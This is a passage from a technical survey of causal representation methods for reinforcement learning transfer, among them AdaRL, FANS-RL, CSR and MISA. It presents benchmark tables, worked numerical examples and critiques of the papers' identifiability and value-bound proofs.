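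The researchers had to choose the number of factors in advance. They used one for cart-pole. For Pong, a simple table tennis video game, they used one for image size or noise, two for rotation and three for colour. These choices fit the changes they had made, but in an unfamiliar environment they would not know what had changed.

Random actions were enough to collect useful data in these games. In the gravity version of cart-pole, the researchers found little difference between latent parameters learned from random behaviour and those learned from good policies. Random actions may not be enough for tasks such as GRADER's door puzzle, where they almost never reveal what opens the door.

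After fitting the model, AdaRL trains one policy in all the source environments at once:

$$a_t = \pi^*\big(s_t^{\min},\, \theta_k^{\min}\big)$$

The superscript marks the state variables and factors that the selection rule kept. Domain randomization trains over a similar mix of environments, but a policy that receives only the current state must respond to that state in the same way under weak and strong gravity. AdaRL's policy also receives a number that represents gravity, so it can act differently for each value.

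### Estimating a factor from a few samples

In the target environment, the agent collects a few sequences of experience. It keeps all network weights and masks fixed and adjusts only the change factors until the model fits the new data. It then passes the relevant factors to the policy, which needs no further training.

The cart-pole equations show why a small sample can be enough. In one example, the pole has a mass of 0.1 kg and $l = 0.5$ m, and the cart and pole have a combined mass of 1.1 kg. If the pole starts at rest, leaning 5 degrees, and the cart receives no push, the pole's angular velocity after 0.02 seconds is about 0.16 degrees per second for each m/s² of gravity. A measured value of 2.4 degrees per second therefore implies a gravity of about 15 m/s².

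If each measurement has a typical error of 0.5 degrees per second, one measurement gives an estimate of gravity with a typical error of about 3.1 m/s². Averaging 50 independent measurements reduces the error to about 0.44 m/s². Learning the equations themselves from 50 noisy measurements would be much harder.

The data must come from states where the factor has an effect. If the pole is still and exactly upright, its response to a push depends on the masses but not on gravity, so repeating this measurement would not reveal gravity. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent moves through a grid with a hidden wind. While the agent moves along the wall that the wind blows towards, the wall stops it from drifting, so its movements do not reveal the wind.

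### Cart-pole with the true state

Huang and colleagues trained cart-pole agents at gravities of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 m/s² and tested them at 15 (interpolation) and 55 (extrapolation). In another experiment, they trained agents with cart masses from 0.5 to 4.5 kg and tested them at 1.0 and 5.5 kg. They also varied gravity and mass together.

They compared AdaRL with PEARL and with CAVIA, another meta-learning method, which adapts a small set of context parameters to a new task and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Neither method separates changes by which part of the environment they affect. They also compared AdaRL with a pooled agent that learned one fixed model from all the source data, an "oracle" trained entirely in the target environment, and a version of AdaRL without masks, which treated every variable as connected to every other.

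The table shows average scores over 30 random seeds when the agents received the true state and 50 target samples. AdaRL's standard deviation is in brackets.

| Target | Pooled | CAVIA | PEARL | AdaRL without masks | AdaRL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, interpolation | 1,099 | 1,603 | 1,647 | 1,941 | 2,218 (±982) | 2,486 |
| Gravity, extrapolation | 205 | 392 | 435 | 440 | 508 (±138) | 694 |
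| Mass, interpolation | 749 | 2,140 | 1,784 | 1,946 | 2,260 (±683) | 2,678 |
| Mass, extrapolation | 371 | 973 | 794 | 875 | 1,002 (±273) | 1,406 |
| Both, interpolation | 365 | 1,013 | 1,261 | 1,157 | 1,428 (±496) | 1,984 |
| Both, extrapolation | 337 | 648 | 544 | 596 | 689 (±273) | 939 |

Apart from the oracle, AdaRL had the highest average in every row. At a gravity of 55, it scored 304 points more than pooled training. The version without masks scored 235 more, so estimating a factor accounts for about three quarters of the improvement and the causal structure for the rest. Without masks, AdaRL did about as well as PEARL.

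Scores varied widely between runs. In the gravity extrapolation test, the difference between AdaRL and PEARL was 74 points, which is smaller than either method's standard deviation but statistically significant over the 30 seeds. In gravity interpolation, AdaRL's lead over CAVIA, PEARL and AdaRL without masks was not significant.

A gravity of 55 may also be hard for any agent that can only push left or right with a fixed force. In the usual version of this simulator, the push is 10 newtons and the cart and pole together weigh 1.1 kg. If the researchers kept those settings, a push could keep a still pole from falling further at a lean of up to about 31 degrees when gravity is 15, but only about 9 degrees when it is 55. This would help explain why even the oracle's score dropped from 2,486 to 694.

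None of the baselines received the true gravity as an input, so the table cannot show how much of AdaRL's remaining gap to the oracle comes from a poor gravity estimate and how much from a policy that never trained above a gravity of 40. A poor estimate seems the less likely cause, because the learned gravity factor was nearly linear in the true gravity and changed little with the sample size.

### How much do more samples help?

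Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with 20 and 10,000 target samples. They report that AdaRL's advantage is larger with less data, but this does not hold in every test. At a gravity of 55, its lead over PEARL was 34 points with 20 samples, 74 with 50 and 19 with 10,000. In mass extrapolation with 10,000 samples, PEARL outscored AdaRL, 1,295 to 1,264.

Some score differences between sample sizes cannot come from better estimates. AdaRL's average score in mass extrapolation fell from 1,114 with 20 samples to 1,002 with 50. The pooled agent's score at a gravity of 55 rose from 205 in the 50-sample experiment to 349 in the 10,000-sample one, although the paper describes this agent as a fixed model of the source data.

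The paper also calls the target data rollouts, meaning sequences of steps. If each sample is a 40-step trial like those in the source data, 50 samples contain 2,000 steps. This is many more than 50 single transitions, but still few compared with the 400,000 steps collected in each source environment.

### The same task from images

In the second set of cart-pole experiments, the agents saw single images instead of the true state. These experiments include the policy similarity metric, which matches states whose best behaviour is similar. The scores again use 50 target samples and 30 seeds.

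| Target | Pooled | Policy similarity | AdaRL without masks | AdaRL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, interpolation | 1,032 | 1,440 | 1,461 | 1,697 (±1,002) | 1,931 |
| Gravity, extrapolation | 70 | 274 | 299 | 353 (±80) | 409 |
| Mass, interpolation | 609 | 1,892 | 1,885 | 1,913 (±378) | 2,005 |
| Mass, extrapolation | 216 | 1,033 | 1,220 | 1,468 (±837) | 1,499 |
| Image noise, interpolation | 942 | 5,280 | 5,541 | 7,817 (±3,010) | 8,641 |
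| Image noise, extrapolation | 1,003 | 2,741 | 2,019 | 3,641 (±841) | 4,465 |

AdaRL clearly outscored policy similarity in most tests, but only barely when the cart's mass was within the training range. With 10,000 target samples at a gravity of 55, policy similarity scored 457 and AdaRL scored 411. Both beat the oracle's 409, so the oracle's score is not a strict upper limit.

Meta-Q-learning, a meta-learning method that reuses earlier experience, often scored closest to AdaRL. At a gravity of 55 it scored 331, and AdaRL's lead of 23 points was not significant.

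AdaRL's largest gains came when image noise changed, the one factor that the selection rule leaves out of the policy. With light noise, AdaRL scored 7,817, compared with 942 for pooled training. The agent had to adapt how it interpreted images, even though the rule implies that the best action in each state had not changed.

### Rotated screens and new rewards in Pong

Huang and colleagues also changed Pong's orientation, colours, image size and noise. The agents trained at rotations of 0 and 180 degrees, for example, and then played at 90 or 270. This table gives average scores with 50 target samples for the two new rotations and the extrapolation tests of the other changes. The third column contains the best result among progressive networks, policy similarity and meta-Q-learning. (Progressive networks keep their old weights and learn new connections to them.)

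| Target | Pooled | Best of three other methods | AdaRL without masks | AdaRL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated 90 degrees | 6.2 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 19.0 | 18.7 |
| Rotated 270 degrees | 6.4 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 19.9 |
| White background | 8.3 | 17.7 | 17.9 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| Image reduced by a factor of 9 | 6.6 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
| Strongest image noise | 6.0 | 15.8 | 14.7 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

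The masks made a larger difference here than in most cart-pole tests. With a yellow background, however, AdaRL scored 19.1 and policy similarity 19.0.

The paper counts 90 degrees as interpolation and 270 as extrapolation, but these labels do not fit angles well. Because 360 degrees is the same as 0, both targets lie halfway between the training rotations of 0 and 180 degrees. The factors that AdaRL estimated for both targets from 50 samples also fell between the values for the two training rotations.

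In another set of Pong tests, the reward depended on the distance $d$ between the paddle's centre and the point where the ball hit it. One version used a reward of $k_1 d/L$, where $L$ is half the paddle's length and $k_1$ differed between environments. AdaRL stood out less in these tests. In the extrapolation test with 50 samples, it scored 6.1 and meta-Q-learning scored 6.2.

If these hits are the only source of reward, the agent doesn't need a new policy for this test, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. The selection rule still keeps $k_1$ because $k_1$ affects the reward. Experiments with a simulated cheetah and ant test changed goals better, because the agents had to run at different target speeds. AdaRL did better than CAVIA in both (−81.7 versus −86.5 for the cheetah, where 0 is best), but it used 50,000 samples from the target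 environment.

### What the identifiability theorem covers

AdaRL proves that enough data determine the graph if the agent observes all the state variables and the Markov condition and faithfulness hold. The graph includes the masks among states, actions and rewards, and it shows which parts of the dynamics or reward change between environments.

The proof treats the environment's index as another variable. In cart-pole, once the old position and velocity are known, the index does not help predict the new position, so the position equation has not changed. It does help predict the new angular velocity, because gravity differs between environments, so that equation has changed. Time order determines the direction of each arrow, since the old state cannot depend on the new one. The proof also assumes that no combination of other variables can hide a change. Without this assumption, the test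 may miss some changes.

The theorem does not identify the change factors. *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends AdaRL to factors that drift over time and notes that data cannot determine the dimensions of hidden factors. An agent can learn that the velocity equations changed without learning whether one physical property changed or several.

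The theorem also does not apply to the image experiments, where the agent had to construct its own state variables. An encoder might store the sum and the difference of the pole's angle and the cart's position instead of each separately. This would lose no information, but the arrows between the new variables would differ from those in the original graph. The cart-pole model had 20 latent variables for a state with only four, so many different graphs could describe the same game.

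For images, Huang and colleagues prove only that certain statistical patterns can narrow down where a change occurred. For instance, if the images have the same distribution in every environment but the relation between actions and rewards differs, only the reward function has changed. The evidence that AdaRL learns useful graphs from images is therefore empirical. The masks improved the scores, and the gravity factor followed the true gravity, but neither result shows that the arrows in the graphs were correct.

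AdaRL's PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the expected error in a new environment, does not establish this either.

### Should an agent adapt or ignore what varies?

Huang and colleagues argue against keeping only the features that all environments share, for two reasons. First, the shared part can shrink as the number of environments grows. If one environment changes gravity, another the cart's mass and a third the track's friction, the only equations that stay the same are those that update position and angle from the velocities, which don't describe the effect of a push. Data from more environments would then leave the agent with less information it could use. Second, the parts that vary can help with prediction and control. A robot that has information about how slippery the floor is can walk faster on a dry floor and more carefully on a wet one.

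These arguments carry more weight when gravity varies than when only the wall's colour does.

But adaptation can be worthwhile even when the change is purely visual, as the cart-pole tests with noisy images showed. Similarly, when Da Costa Cunha and colleagues trained agents on clean images and tested them with visual distractions in a car racing game and a pendulum task, adapting with a small amount of target data significantly improved on zero-shot transfer.

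The main objection to estimating a change factor is that zero-shot transfer provides no target data to estimate it from. An agent could instead use the average of the source factors, as in the hidden-parameter block MDP experiments. In AdaRL's gravity test, the average of the five source gravities is 21, which would be a reasonable guess for a target gravity of 15 but a poor one for 55. Collecting target data can also be costly or dangerous. A few failed attempts do no harm in a simulated cart-pole, but a real robot might fall before it has learned how slippery the floor is.

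An agent can avoid a separate collection phase by estimating the factor while it acts. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates an estimate of the hidden dynamics at every time step, without labels for the training environments. A network learns to make this estimate by inferring actions from the movement they cause and by predicting later latent states. The paper adds this network to TD-JEPA, a method that prepares an agent in advance for many possible rewards. Plain TD-JEPA failed when the dynamics varied between environments. With the estimates, it could adapt, and its results on test environments improved with more training environments.

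The agent still has to guess the changed factor's value when it chooses its first actions in a new environment, because it has not yet seen their effects. A wrong guess matters little if the agent can correct a poor first action, but if the first mistake ends the episode, the agent needs a policy that is safe for every plausible value of the factor, even if it could estimate that value a moment later.

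## What if the environment keeps changing or gains new variables?

AdaRL estimates the change factors from a few target samples and then treats them as constant. If a cart's track slowly ices over, any estimate of the friction soon goes out of date. AdaRL also uses the same state variables in every environment, so when a second cart appears on the track, the model has no variable for its position, even though that position affects what happens next.

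### Change factors with their own dynamics

Feng and colleagues extended AdaRL to environments that keep changing. In their method, FANS-RL (2022), the change factors evolve over time like the state:

$$\theta_{j,t} = g\big(c_j \odot \theta_{t-1},\, \epsilon_t\big)$$

The mask $c_j$ selects which earlier factors influence factor $j$, and $\epsilon_t$ is random noise. The dynamics factors and the reward factors each have their own equation of this form.

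A smooth function $g$ describes drift, and a piecewise constant one describes abrupt jumps. Drift can continue from one episode to the next, because the model counts time over the agent's whole lifetime. Jumps can occur between episodes or within them, but the agent has to know when they happen. Jumps within an episode always come at the same steps.

In one test, a simulated cheetah runs against a wind whose force in episode $i$ is $10 + 10\sin(0.5\,i)$. If the force is now 15, it will be about 18.5 in the next episode if the wind is rising, but about 10.2 if it is falling, so the current force is not enough to predict the next one. The model also needs a second number to represent the direction of change, which it can learn because $\theta$ has several components.

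FANS-RL works in four steps:

1. Collect some experience and fit the model, including its masks.
2. Select state variables and change factors by AdaRL's rule, and leave the masks fixed from then on.
3. While acting, predict the current factors from the previous ones. For drift, do this at every step and start each episode with the last value from the previous one. For jumps, do it only at the known times.
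4. Give the policy the selected variables and factors, then use the new experience to update both the model and the policy, which learns with SAC.

A recurrent network infers the factors from the states, actions and rewards so far, and a second network predicts their next values. Training penalizes disagreement between the two networks and large changes in the factors from one step to the next. The paper is unclear about which network's output the policy uses, because the policy takes the inferred factors in the text but only the predictions in the pseudocode. If no new observation corrected those predictions, their errors could build up.

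### Results under wind, weight and target changes

Feng and colleagues compared FANS-RL with plain SAC, with an oracle that knew the true changes, and with three methods that summarize all changes in a shared set of numbers (LILAC, TRIO and VariBAD). The table gives final returns averaged over ten runs for the cheetah and for Minitaur, a simulated four-legged robot.

| What changed | SAC | Best of the three | FANS-RL | Oracle |
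|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah: wind, between episodes | −113.4 | −70.1 | −32.6 | −24.4 |
| Cheetah: wind, within episodes | −107.5 | −65.1 | −54.0 | −48.2 |
| Cheetah: wind, smoothly (LILAC only) | −112.0 | −58.4 | −24.8 | −12.3 |
| Cheetah: target speed | −131.5 | −53.1 | −38.7 | −10.9 |
| Cheetah: wind and target speed | −105.3 | −38.6 | −36.2 | −15.2 |
| Minitaur: mass, smoothly (LILAC only) | −6.1 | −5.5 | 6.3 | 31.3 |
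| Minitaur: mass, within episodes | −9.6 | 8.5 | 20.2 | 44.9 |
| Minitaur: mass and target speed | −8.7 | 21.5 | 40.2 | 43.0 |

Apart from the oracle, FANS-RL came first in every row. Separate factors should help most when several things change at once, but the evidence for this is mixed. FANS-RL had a large lead on Minitaur when both mass and target speed changed, but its lead over LILAC and VariBAD on the cheetah was not significant when both wind and target speed changed.

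In one test, a robot arm working from camera images had to insert a peg at a position that changed randomly between episodes. FANS-RL reached an average return of 18.01, compared with 12.45 for ZeUS, the best of four earlier methods. Because the position was random, the agent could not have predicted it from the factors' dynamics and must have inferred it during the episode. The results for a simpler reaching task are hard to interpret, because the oracle's published return is 6.4 even though the stated reward is minus a distance and so can never be positive.

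When Feng and colleagues removed parts of the method, performance dropped most without the factored representation. They also found that episodes with similar target speeds had nearly identical learned factors, even hundreds of episodes apart, so the policy could reuse what it had learned when an old speed returned.

### Changes that FANS-RL cannot follow

Like AdaRL, FANS-RL cannot add an arrow to its graph after learning it. If gravity was the only thing that varied while it learned the graph, Feng and colleagues expect FANS-RL to perform poorly when the wind starts to change.

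The identifiability proof works like AdaRL's, with time in place of the environment's index. It assumes that the factors are smooth functions of time, so it doesn't cover abrupt jumps or the random noise in the model's own equation.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows changes at irregular times within an episode. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) allows latent variables to affect each other within a single time step, which FANS-RL rules out. Such effects appear when measurements are infrequent, for example when two balls collide and separate between camera frames.

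### When no parameter value explains the new task

CoinRun's easy levels contain a few stationary obstacles, while its hardest levels add moving enemies. Adjusting a background-colour factor cannot represent an enemy's position. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, ICLR 2025) introduces CSR for such cases. Tasks arrive one after another, and the agent has stored experience only from the current task.

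The first step is to look for an explanation that needs no new variables. CSR freezes its model and adjusts only the change factor $\theta$, then measures how well it predicts the next image:

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1}\|_2^2$$

The threshold is the final value of this error on the first task. If a CoinRun level has only a new background, a new $\theta$ can bring the error below the threshold, and the agent keeps its old policy and gives it the new $\theta$ as input. If the level has enemies that the model cannot represent, the error stays high. This check takes up to 2,000 training steps in cart-pole and 250,000 in CoinRun.

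If the check fails, CSR adds latent variables by widening the input and output layers of its networks. It searches for how many to add, scoring each number by the drop in prediction error minus 0.01 per variable, so three new variables are worthwhile only if they reduce the error by more than 0.03. In CoinRun, the new variables can record where the enemies are. CSR then fine-tunes the old policy and trains new connections to these variables.

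In the last step, CSR prunes the expanded model while it trains, using a penalty on arrows as AdaRL does. CSR then drops any variable that doesn't affect the image, the reward or another state variable, though a later task can bring it back. AdaRL's rule is stricter because it keeps only causal ancestors of the reward. CSR would keep a variable for a drifting cloud, for example, because the cloud affects the image.

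### How well did CSR adapt?

Yang, Huang and colleagues ran each experiment five times. They compared CSR with AdaRL and with Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined experience. In cart-pole, the agents received images and faced four tasks in a row. The maximum score was 500.

| Cart-pole task | Dreamer | AdaRL | CSR | Steps CSR needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
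| 1. Original | 500.0 | 500.0 | 500.0 | 50,000 |
| 2. New gravity and cart mass | 397.6 | 468.0 | 500.0 | 2,000 |
| 3. Friction on the track | 311.6 | 410.0 | 500.0 | 4,000 |
| 4. Six possible pushes instead of two | 356.3 | 407.5 | 500.0 | 10,000 |

The friction task is weaker evidence about new physical variables than it seems. The friction coefficient cycled between 0.0003, 0.0005 and 0.0007, so with ordinary gravity and a combined mass of 1.1 kg, friction is less than 0.01 newtons, under a thousandth of the usual 10-newton push. The researchers also coloured the track to show the friction, so the other agents may have struggled mainly with the new images. In the fourth task, CSR did not have to detect the new pushes, because an agent can see which actions it has.

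CSR's perfect score on the second task may just mean that its old left-right policy still worked. That policy had trained with only one value of $\theta$, so it had no experience responding to another.

In a synthetic environment, the researchers could add state variables directly. CSR learned from 100 episodes of 256 steps per task, and its advantage was largest after new variables were added. In CoinRun, it learned the harder levels faster than the other methods, and its reconstructed images included the new enemies, which the other methods' images left out.

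The Atari tests used four combinations of game mode and difficulty for each of five games. This table shows average final scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Game | Dreamer | AdaRL | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,010 (±339) | 1,148 (±126) | 1,587 (±127) |
| Bank Heist | 1,314 (±342) | 1,285 (±132) | 1,454 (±179) |
| Crazy Climber | 68,027 (±15,629) | 62,565 (±15,162) | 88,307 (±18,030) |
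| Gopher | 5,607 (±1,983) | 5,360 (±1,736) | 6,719 (±1,703) |
| Pong | 18.0 (±3.1) | 17.6 (±2.7) | 19.6 (±1.1) |

CSR had the highest average score in all five games, but with five runs each, only its lead in Alien is large compared with the variation between runs. Without masks, it learned more slowly and scored lower on Atari. Searching for the number of new variables gave better results than choosing it at random or fixing it in advance, but it requires training models of several sizes, which Yang, Huang and colleagues describe as very time-consuming.

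### What the identifiability theorems require

CSR's first theorem gives conditions under which each learned variable corresponds to one of the original latent variables, though possibly on a different scale. Images and rewards must contain enough information to recover the state, and variables must not affect each other within a time step. Each variable must also depend on the previous state in a sufficiently different way. If the Markov condition and faithfulness also hold, the masks are identifiable too.

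The theorem for change factors requires linear dynamics:

$$s_t = A s_{t-1} + B a_{t-1} + C\theta + \epsilon_t$$

Here $\theta$ adds the same amount in every state. Cart-pole does not fit this equation, because gravity has no effect on an upright pole and a growing effect as the pole leans. For nonlinear dynamics, the paper's only evidence comes from experiments, where the learned factor rose or fell steadily with the true one.

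Even in the linear case, the published proof establishes less than the theorem states. It shows that the learned factors contain the same information as the true ones, but not that they match one to one. As with AdaRL's latent variables, a model could instead store sums and differences of the true factors and adjust $C$ to compensate.

Newly added variables are identifiable if they meet the first theorem's conditions and if the current image and reward determine them. An enemy's position can meet the second condition, but its velocity generally cannot because a single frame doesn't show it.

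### Mistaking a new value for a new variable

The theorems do not guarantee that CSR's threshold leads to the right decision. Suppose the average squared error per pixel was 0.010 on the first task, and the new task has the same variables but a noisier camera. If the noise adds 0.005 of unpredictable error, the error can't fall below 0.015, and CSR adds unnecessary variables.

The opposite mistake is also possible. An enemy that covers 20 pixels of a 64-by-64 image adds only about 0.0012 to the average error if the squared error at each of those pixels is 0.25. If the new background is easier to predict, the average error can stay below the threshold even though the agent still cannot detect the enemy.

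Yang, Huang and colleagues report that new variables commonly raised the error tenfold or more, while new parameter values left it low. But CSR does not necessarily add one variable for each new physical variable. In cart-pole, it added four on average, although friction was the only new physical variable.

CSR also expanded its model in Atari games that gained no obvious new objects. When the researchers switched off the added variables in Crazy Climber, the climber disappeared from the reconstructed image. They take this as evidence that the new variables captured what had changed. But the climber had been in the game from the start, so the new variables must also encode information that the old ones used to encode.

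### Noticing a change in time

CSR assumes that the start of each new task is known, but a robot whose motor wears out while it walks has to detect the change itself. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) explains that methods for detecting such changes have to balance false alarms against delay.

Everest Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, tested a detector that uses a world model's own prediction error. A fixed threshold causes false alarms, because this error also varies while the agent is still learning. The detector therefore measures how many standard deviations $z_t$ the latest error lies above its recent average, and adds up the excess:

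$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

The detector signals a change when $S_t$ exceeds 8. If the error jumps by three standard deviations, each reading adds 2.5 to $S_t$, and the fourth triggers the alarm. With one reading every 100 frames, that takes about 400 frames. When gravity doubled for a simulated walker, the delay was 200 to 1,000 frames, with no false alarm beforehand. Slow drift could escape detection because the recent average rises along with the error.

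### Deciding what to forget

After an environment changes, an agent's stored experience still describes the old one. Yang compared three responses: continuing to train on all the data, resetting the dynamics model, and keeping the model but dropping all except the latest 10,000 stored transitions. Each response began exactly when the dynamics changed, so that the detector's delay would not affect the comparison. The table shows average returns over three runs.

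| Change | Frames since change | Keep all data | Reset model | Drop old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Dropping old data led to the fastest recovery, though resetting the model eventually worked about as well. But when gravity rose by only half, much of the old experience was still valid, and the agent that kept all its data recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that dropped its data levelled off at about 716. These results come from a single walking task, and the world model had no causal structure to identify which parts of the old data still applied.

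Forgetting is also a problem if old conditions return. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) studies a hidden parameter that drifts and may come back to earlier values, so the agent has to adapt without losing what it knew. CSR stores a separate $\theta$ for each task, but after an expansion it retrains the shared model only on data from the current task. Its published scores measure how well it learns each new task, not whether it can still do the old ones.

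### World models that grow with every task

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents MIST-WM, a method that allows the latent state to grow at every new task, which removes the need to decide when to expand. The method then learns a mask that selects the part of the state needed for the task. The selected variables have to predict the reward, and a penalty keeps their number small.

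The agent also chooses actions that make hidden differences visible, such as lifting two cubes to find out which is heavier.

MIST-WM's formal target includes only the variables that directly affect the reward and the direct causes of those variables, not earlier causal ancestors. It would therefore exclude a changing wind that alters a cart's velocity, which then alters its position and so the reward. The learned mask might still keep the wind, because Feng, Zheng and colleagues treat their training objective as a practical substitute that need not recover the exact variables.

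Adding variables does not help if the agent fails to recognize what it has already learned. *Before We Adapt* (2026) distinguishes between reusing old knowledge, adapting it and acquiring new knowledge. Its experiments showed that even reuse can be difficult, because a change in physical conditions can alter how the agent represents things that have stayed the same.

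## What does each approach guarantee about an unseen environment?

An agent has little or no data from an unseen environment, so any guarantee about its performance there depends on assumptions about what that environment shares with the source environments. Structural results give conditions under which enough data determine the true causal graph, or the variables an agent needs. Value bounds limit how wrong an agent's estimate of its return can be in a given environment. Average-case bounds limit the expected error over a distribution of environments, so the error in any one of them can still be large.

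*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) instead assumes an agent that already copes with many shifts and proves what that agent must have learned.

| Result | What it guarantees | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| ICP and linear MISA | Structure: the causal ancestors of the reward | Linear relations; source environments that vary enough; a target that changes only irrelevant variables |
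| CDL | Structure: the arrows between time steps | Fully observed state; Markov condition and faithfulness; no effects within a step |
| AdaRL's graph theorem | Structure: the arrows, and where changes occur | Fully observed state; Markov condition and faithfulness |
| MISA's value bound | Limited value error for a given policy | Shared latent dynamics and rewards; small model errors on every possible observation |
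| Bisimulation value bound | Limited value error from merging similar states | Accurate distances for every pair of states |
| Hidden-parameter block MDP bounds | Limited value error when the dynamics change | Shared rewards; a target parameter close to a known one; small errors everywhere |
| AdaRL's PAC-Bayes bound | Limited average value error | Source and target environments from the same distribution |
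| Richens and Everitt's theorem | A robust agent has learned an approximate causal model | Good decisions under many known shifts; decisions that do not change the environment |

### From one-step errors to value errors

In the MISA paper, Zhang and colleagues bound the value error of a learned model. Let $J_R$ be the model's largest error in predicting the reward, over all observations and actions. Let $J_D$ be the largest Wasserstein distance between the predicted and the true distribution of the next encoding. The constant $L$ limits how sharply the value can change, so that moving the encoding by a distance of 1 changes the value by at most $L$. Then

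$$\big|Q^\pi(x,a) - \bar Q^\pi(\phi(x),a)\big| \le \frac{J_R + \gamma L J_D}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $Q^\pi(x,a)$ is the true expected return from taking action $a$ after observation $x$ and then following policy $\pi$, and $\bar Q^\pi$ is the model's estimate. Each step adds an error of at most $J_R + \gamma L J_D$, and the discounted sum of these errors over an endless episode gives the denominator.

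With both errors at 0.01, $L = 1$ and a discount of 0.99, the bound is $(0.01 + 0.0099)/0.01 = 1.99$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100, so the estimate is off by at most about 2% of the range.

A small $J_D$ does not guarantee a small bound, because the bound also depends on $L$. Shrinking all encodings tenfold would shrink $J_D$ tenfold, but $L$ would grow tenfold and the bound would stay the same. If $L$ is 10 while both errors stay at 0.01, the bound rises to 10.9.

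The bound applies to the estimate for one policy, but an agent compares policies and chooses the one with the highest estimate. In the worst case, the estimate is 1.99 too high for the chosen policy and 1.99 too low for the best policy that the bound covers, so the agent can lose up to 3.98 by choosing wrongly.

### Errors that source data cannot reveal

$J_R$ and $J_D$ are suprema, so they cover the worst observation that any environment in the family could produce. The bound therefore extends to the target environment, but for the same reason it is impossible to check from source data.

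Suppose engineers test a reward model on 10,000 independent source images and never find an error above 0.01. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of images from the same distribution have a larger error. The test puts no limit on the size of those rare errors, or on errors for images from another distribution. If the model is wrong by 0.5 on a single image with a dark wall, $J_R$ is at least 0.5 and the bound rises to about 51, more than half the range.

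The bound also assumes that each image comes from only one latent state. If the same image appears equally often for a state worth 10 and a state worth 0, any single estimate is wrong by at least 5 on average, however much data the agent has. Zhang and colleagues prove a general lower bound for such cases.

A second theorem in the MISA paper replaces the worst observation with a measure of how far the target differs from the source. Suppose the learned dynamics model $T$ has an error below $\delta$ everywhere in the source environment, and the true dynamics move two nearby encodings apart by a factor of at most $L$. (This $L$ limits the dynamics, not the value.) The average error in the target environment is then at most

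$$\delta + 2L\,W_1\big(\rho_{\text{source}}, \rho_{\text{target}}\big)$$

where each $\rho$ is the distribution of encodings that the agent visits in that environment. The proof pairs each target encoding with a source encoding. The model's error at the source encoding is at most $\delta$. Moving from there to the target encoding changes the true next encoding by at most $L$ times the distance, and changes the model's prediction by at most the same amount, which gives the factor of 2. The proof therefore needs the learned model to be as smooth as the true dynamics, although the theorem mentions only the dynamics.

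With $\delta = 0.01$, $L = 1$ and a Wasserstein distance of 0.05, the average error is at most 0.11. If the encoder removes the background completely and the agent behaves the same way in both environments, the distance is 0 and the bound is $\delta$. If the encoder keeps some of the background, the encodings shift and the bound grows.

Engineers could estimate the Wasserstein distance from target observations without rewards, but in zero-shot transfer they don't have those observations in advance. The result also holds only for the policy that produced the two distributions, and it bounds an average, so it can't validly replace $J_D$ in the value bound. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result's requirements are hard to guarantee in practice.

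### What bisimulation distances guarantee

Bisimulation distances lead to a value bound because states that are close together have similar values. The DBC paper considers an agent that merges nearby states into groups. Zhang and colleagues use a metric that multiplies the reward term by $1-c$ and the next-state term by $c$. If $c$ equals the discount and we convert their result to the unweighted distances used earlier, it becomes

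$$\big|V^*(s) - V^*(\phi(s))\big| \le \frac{2(\varepsilon + \mathcal{L})}{1-\gamma}$$

$V^*(s)$ is the best achievable value from state $s$, and $V^*(\phi(s))$ is the best value in the simplified process made of groups. The groups have radius $\varepsilon$. $\mathcal{L}$ is the encoder's largest error in reproducing the distance between any two states, a supremum like $J_R$ and $J_D$.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, distances can reach 100. If $\varepsilon + \mathcal{L} = 0.01$, the bound is 2. If $\varepsilon + \mathcal{L} = 1$, which is 1% of the largest possible distance, the bound is 200. Values never exceed 100, so a bound of 200 rules nothing out. A useful guarantee would require distances accurate to roughly one part in ten thousand.

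However, the proof relies on an older result for the metric that compares all actions. For the policy-dependent distances that DBC learns, the bound can fail. Suppose pushing left in a red state gives a reward of 1 and pushing right gives 0, a green state has the opposite rewards, and each state leads back to itself. An optimal policy gets a reward of 1 per step in both states, so their policy-dependent distance is 0. But an agent that merges them must act the same way in both, so if each colour is equally likely, its expected return is 50 instead of 100.

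Zhang and colleagues also claim that the representation carries over to any new reward whose causal ancestors are among those of the old one. A representation learned for a robot that walks should then also work for running. But the only thing their proof shows about the ancestors is that changing one can make the bisimulation distance positive.

That isn't enough to guarantee transfer. For example, a light might stay red, green or blue for a whole episode, with a reward of 1 per step under red and 0 otherwise. The light's colour is an ancestor of the reward, but bisimulation merges green and blue because the reward is always 0 under both. If a new task gives a reward only under green, an agent using the old encoder cannot tell whether it will be rewarded.

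### When the dynamics change

MISA's bounds require the latent dynamics to be the same everywhere. For hidden-parameter block MDPs, Zhang and colleagues add terms for the change in dynamics. An agent learns an optimal value function in environment $i$ and uses it in environment $j$. According to the published theorem, its value error is at most

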